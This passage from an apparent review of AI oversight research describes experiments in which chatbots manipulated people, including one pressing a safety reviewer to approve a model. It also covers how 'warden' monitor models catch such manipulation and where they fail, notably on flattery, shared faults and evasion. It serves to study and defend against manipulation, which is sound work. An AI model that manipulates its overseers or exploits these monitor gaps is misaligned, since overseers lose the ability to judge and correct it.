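The warden would be worth having only if preventing a bad decision mattered at least 24 times as much as spoiling a good one. That could easily be true for releasing a dangerous model, but it probably isn't for a minor code change. If the two mattered equally, the warden would be worth having only if the AI were manipulative in about a fifth of conversations. These figures may overstate the harm the warden does, because when it alarmed people about an honest request for file access, they often offered the agent just the files it needed.

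Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations, with language models in place of people. In one of the 14 scenarios, a lead researcher pressed a safety reviewer to approve a model despite three unresolved findings from red-teaming. In a comparison across all the scenarios, manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. A company might therefore be able to use a small model to watch a much stronger one. The simulations cost $1,050 in model use, about six cents a conversation. However, the simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how well one would protect an overseer.

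A warden may share the faults of the model it watches. In the human experiment, both were Google Gemini models, and the warden still helped. But the manipulator was following instructions that the warden didn't have, so this was a poor test of shared faults. If training on approval had taught both models to flatter people, the warden might not treat flattery as a problem. The warden's instructions listed false urgency, impersonated authority and guilt as examples of manipulation, but not flattery. The manipulator's instructions didn't mention a warden, so the study also didn't test a system that was trying to evade one.

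Some of the false alarms suggest that the warden was biased towards the user's opinion. In the hiring task, it warned one user about an honest chatbot that had raised doubts about the candidate she preferred. In the investment task, it reinforced some users' wish to avoid the worst outcome and flagged sound advice about average returns as possible manipulation. A warden with this bias would make an overseer suspicious of a system that contradicted her and might not warn her about one that agreed with her.

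Poonsiriwong and colleagues used Meta's Llama to monitor OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them. People with no protection followed 71.7% of its manipulative suggestions, while those who saw warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7%. For example, half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who saw the warnings.

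More demanding protections did no better. People who had to write a reply to each warning followed 63.0% of the suggestions, and those who only received a briefing beforehand followed about 60%. With 30 people in each group, neither group clearly differed from people with no protection. The monitor also raised about four false alarms per person. The main result covers only decisions that followed a manipulative message, so it doesn't show whether people also rejected honest suggestions more often.

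Participants found flattery hard to notice and flagged only 4% of the flattering messages as manipulative. They accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with those messages, but this is weak evidence that the flattery worked, because the suggestions were ordinary ones that they might have accepted anyway.

### Matching the protection to the weakness

Overconfidence is the easiest of these weaknesses to treat. An overseer can record each verdict and how sure she is of it, then compare her confidence with her results on planted faults. Sagarin's experiments suggest that finding her own mistakes will affect her more than a lecture on overconfidence. If she decides first but gets no feedback, she could become more attached to a wrong answer.

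Ideology is harder to guard against, because it can bias an overseer's first judgement before she has read anything from the AI. Hiding her views from the system helps only if it can't guess them, so it helps little when most of her field shares the belief. A reviewer who doesn't hold the belief and can block a decision would probably help more.

Staged disclosure seems the most promising protection against flattery. The overseer records her verdict before she reads the system's message, so a compliment in the message can't influence the verdict. This would work for reviewing code or test results, but not for rating conversations during training, because the flattery is part of what the overseer has to rate. She would need to score accuracy and tone separately, or have a colleague check the facts without seeing the praise. None of these trials tested either arrangement.

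None of these trials used people who oversee AI systems for a living, either. The warnings, tutorials and wardens were tested on students, past fraud victims and other members of the public. The studies that had people decide first did include medical professionals, but the AI was not trying to manipulate them.

Results from the public may not carry over to experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks that resembled their own work. Three of the nine also had experts do such tasks, and found much weaker bias than the other six. Many participants in those six were online workers with little reason to check the AI's answers. Working overseers may therefore have less automation bias for these protections to remove, but the survey did not cover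 flattery or appeals to ideology.
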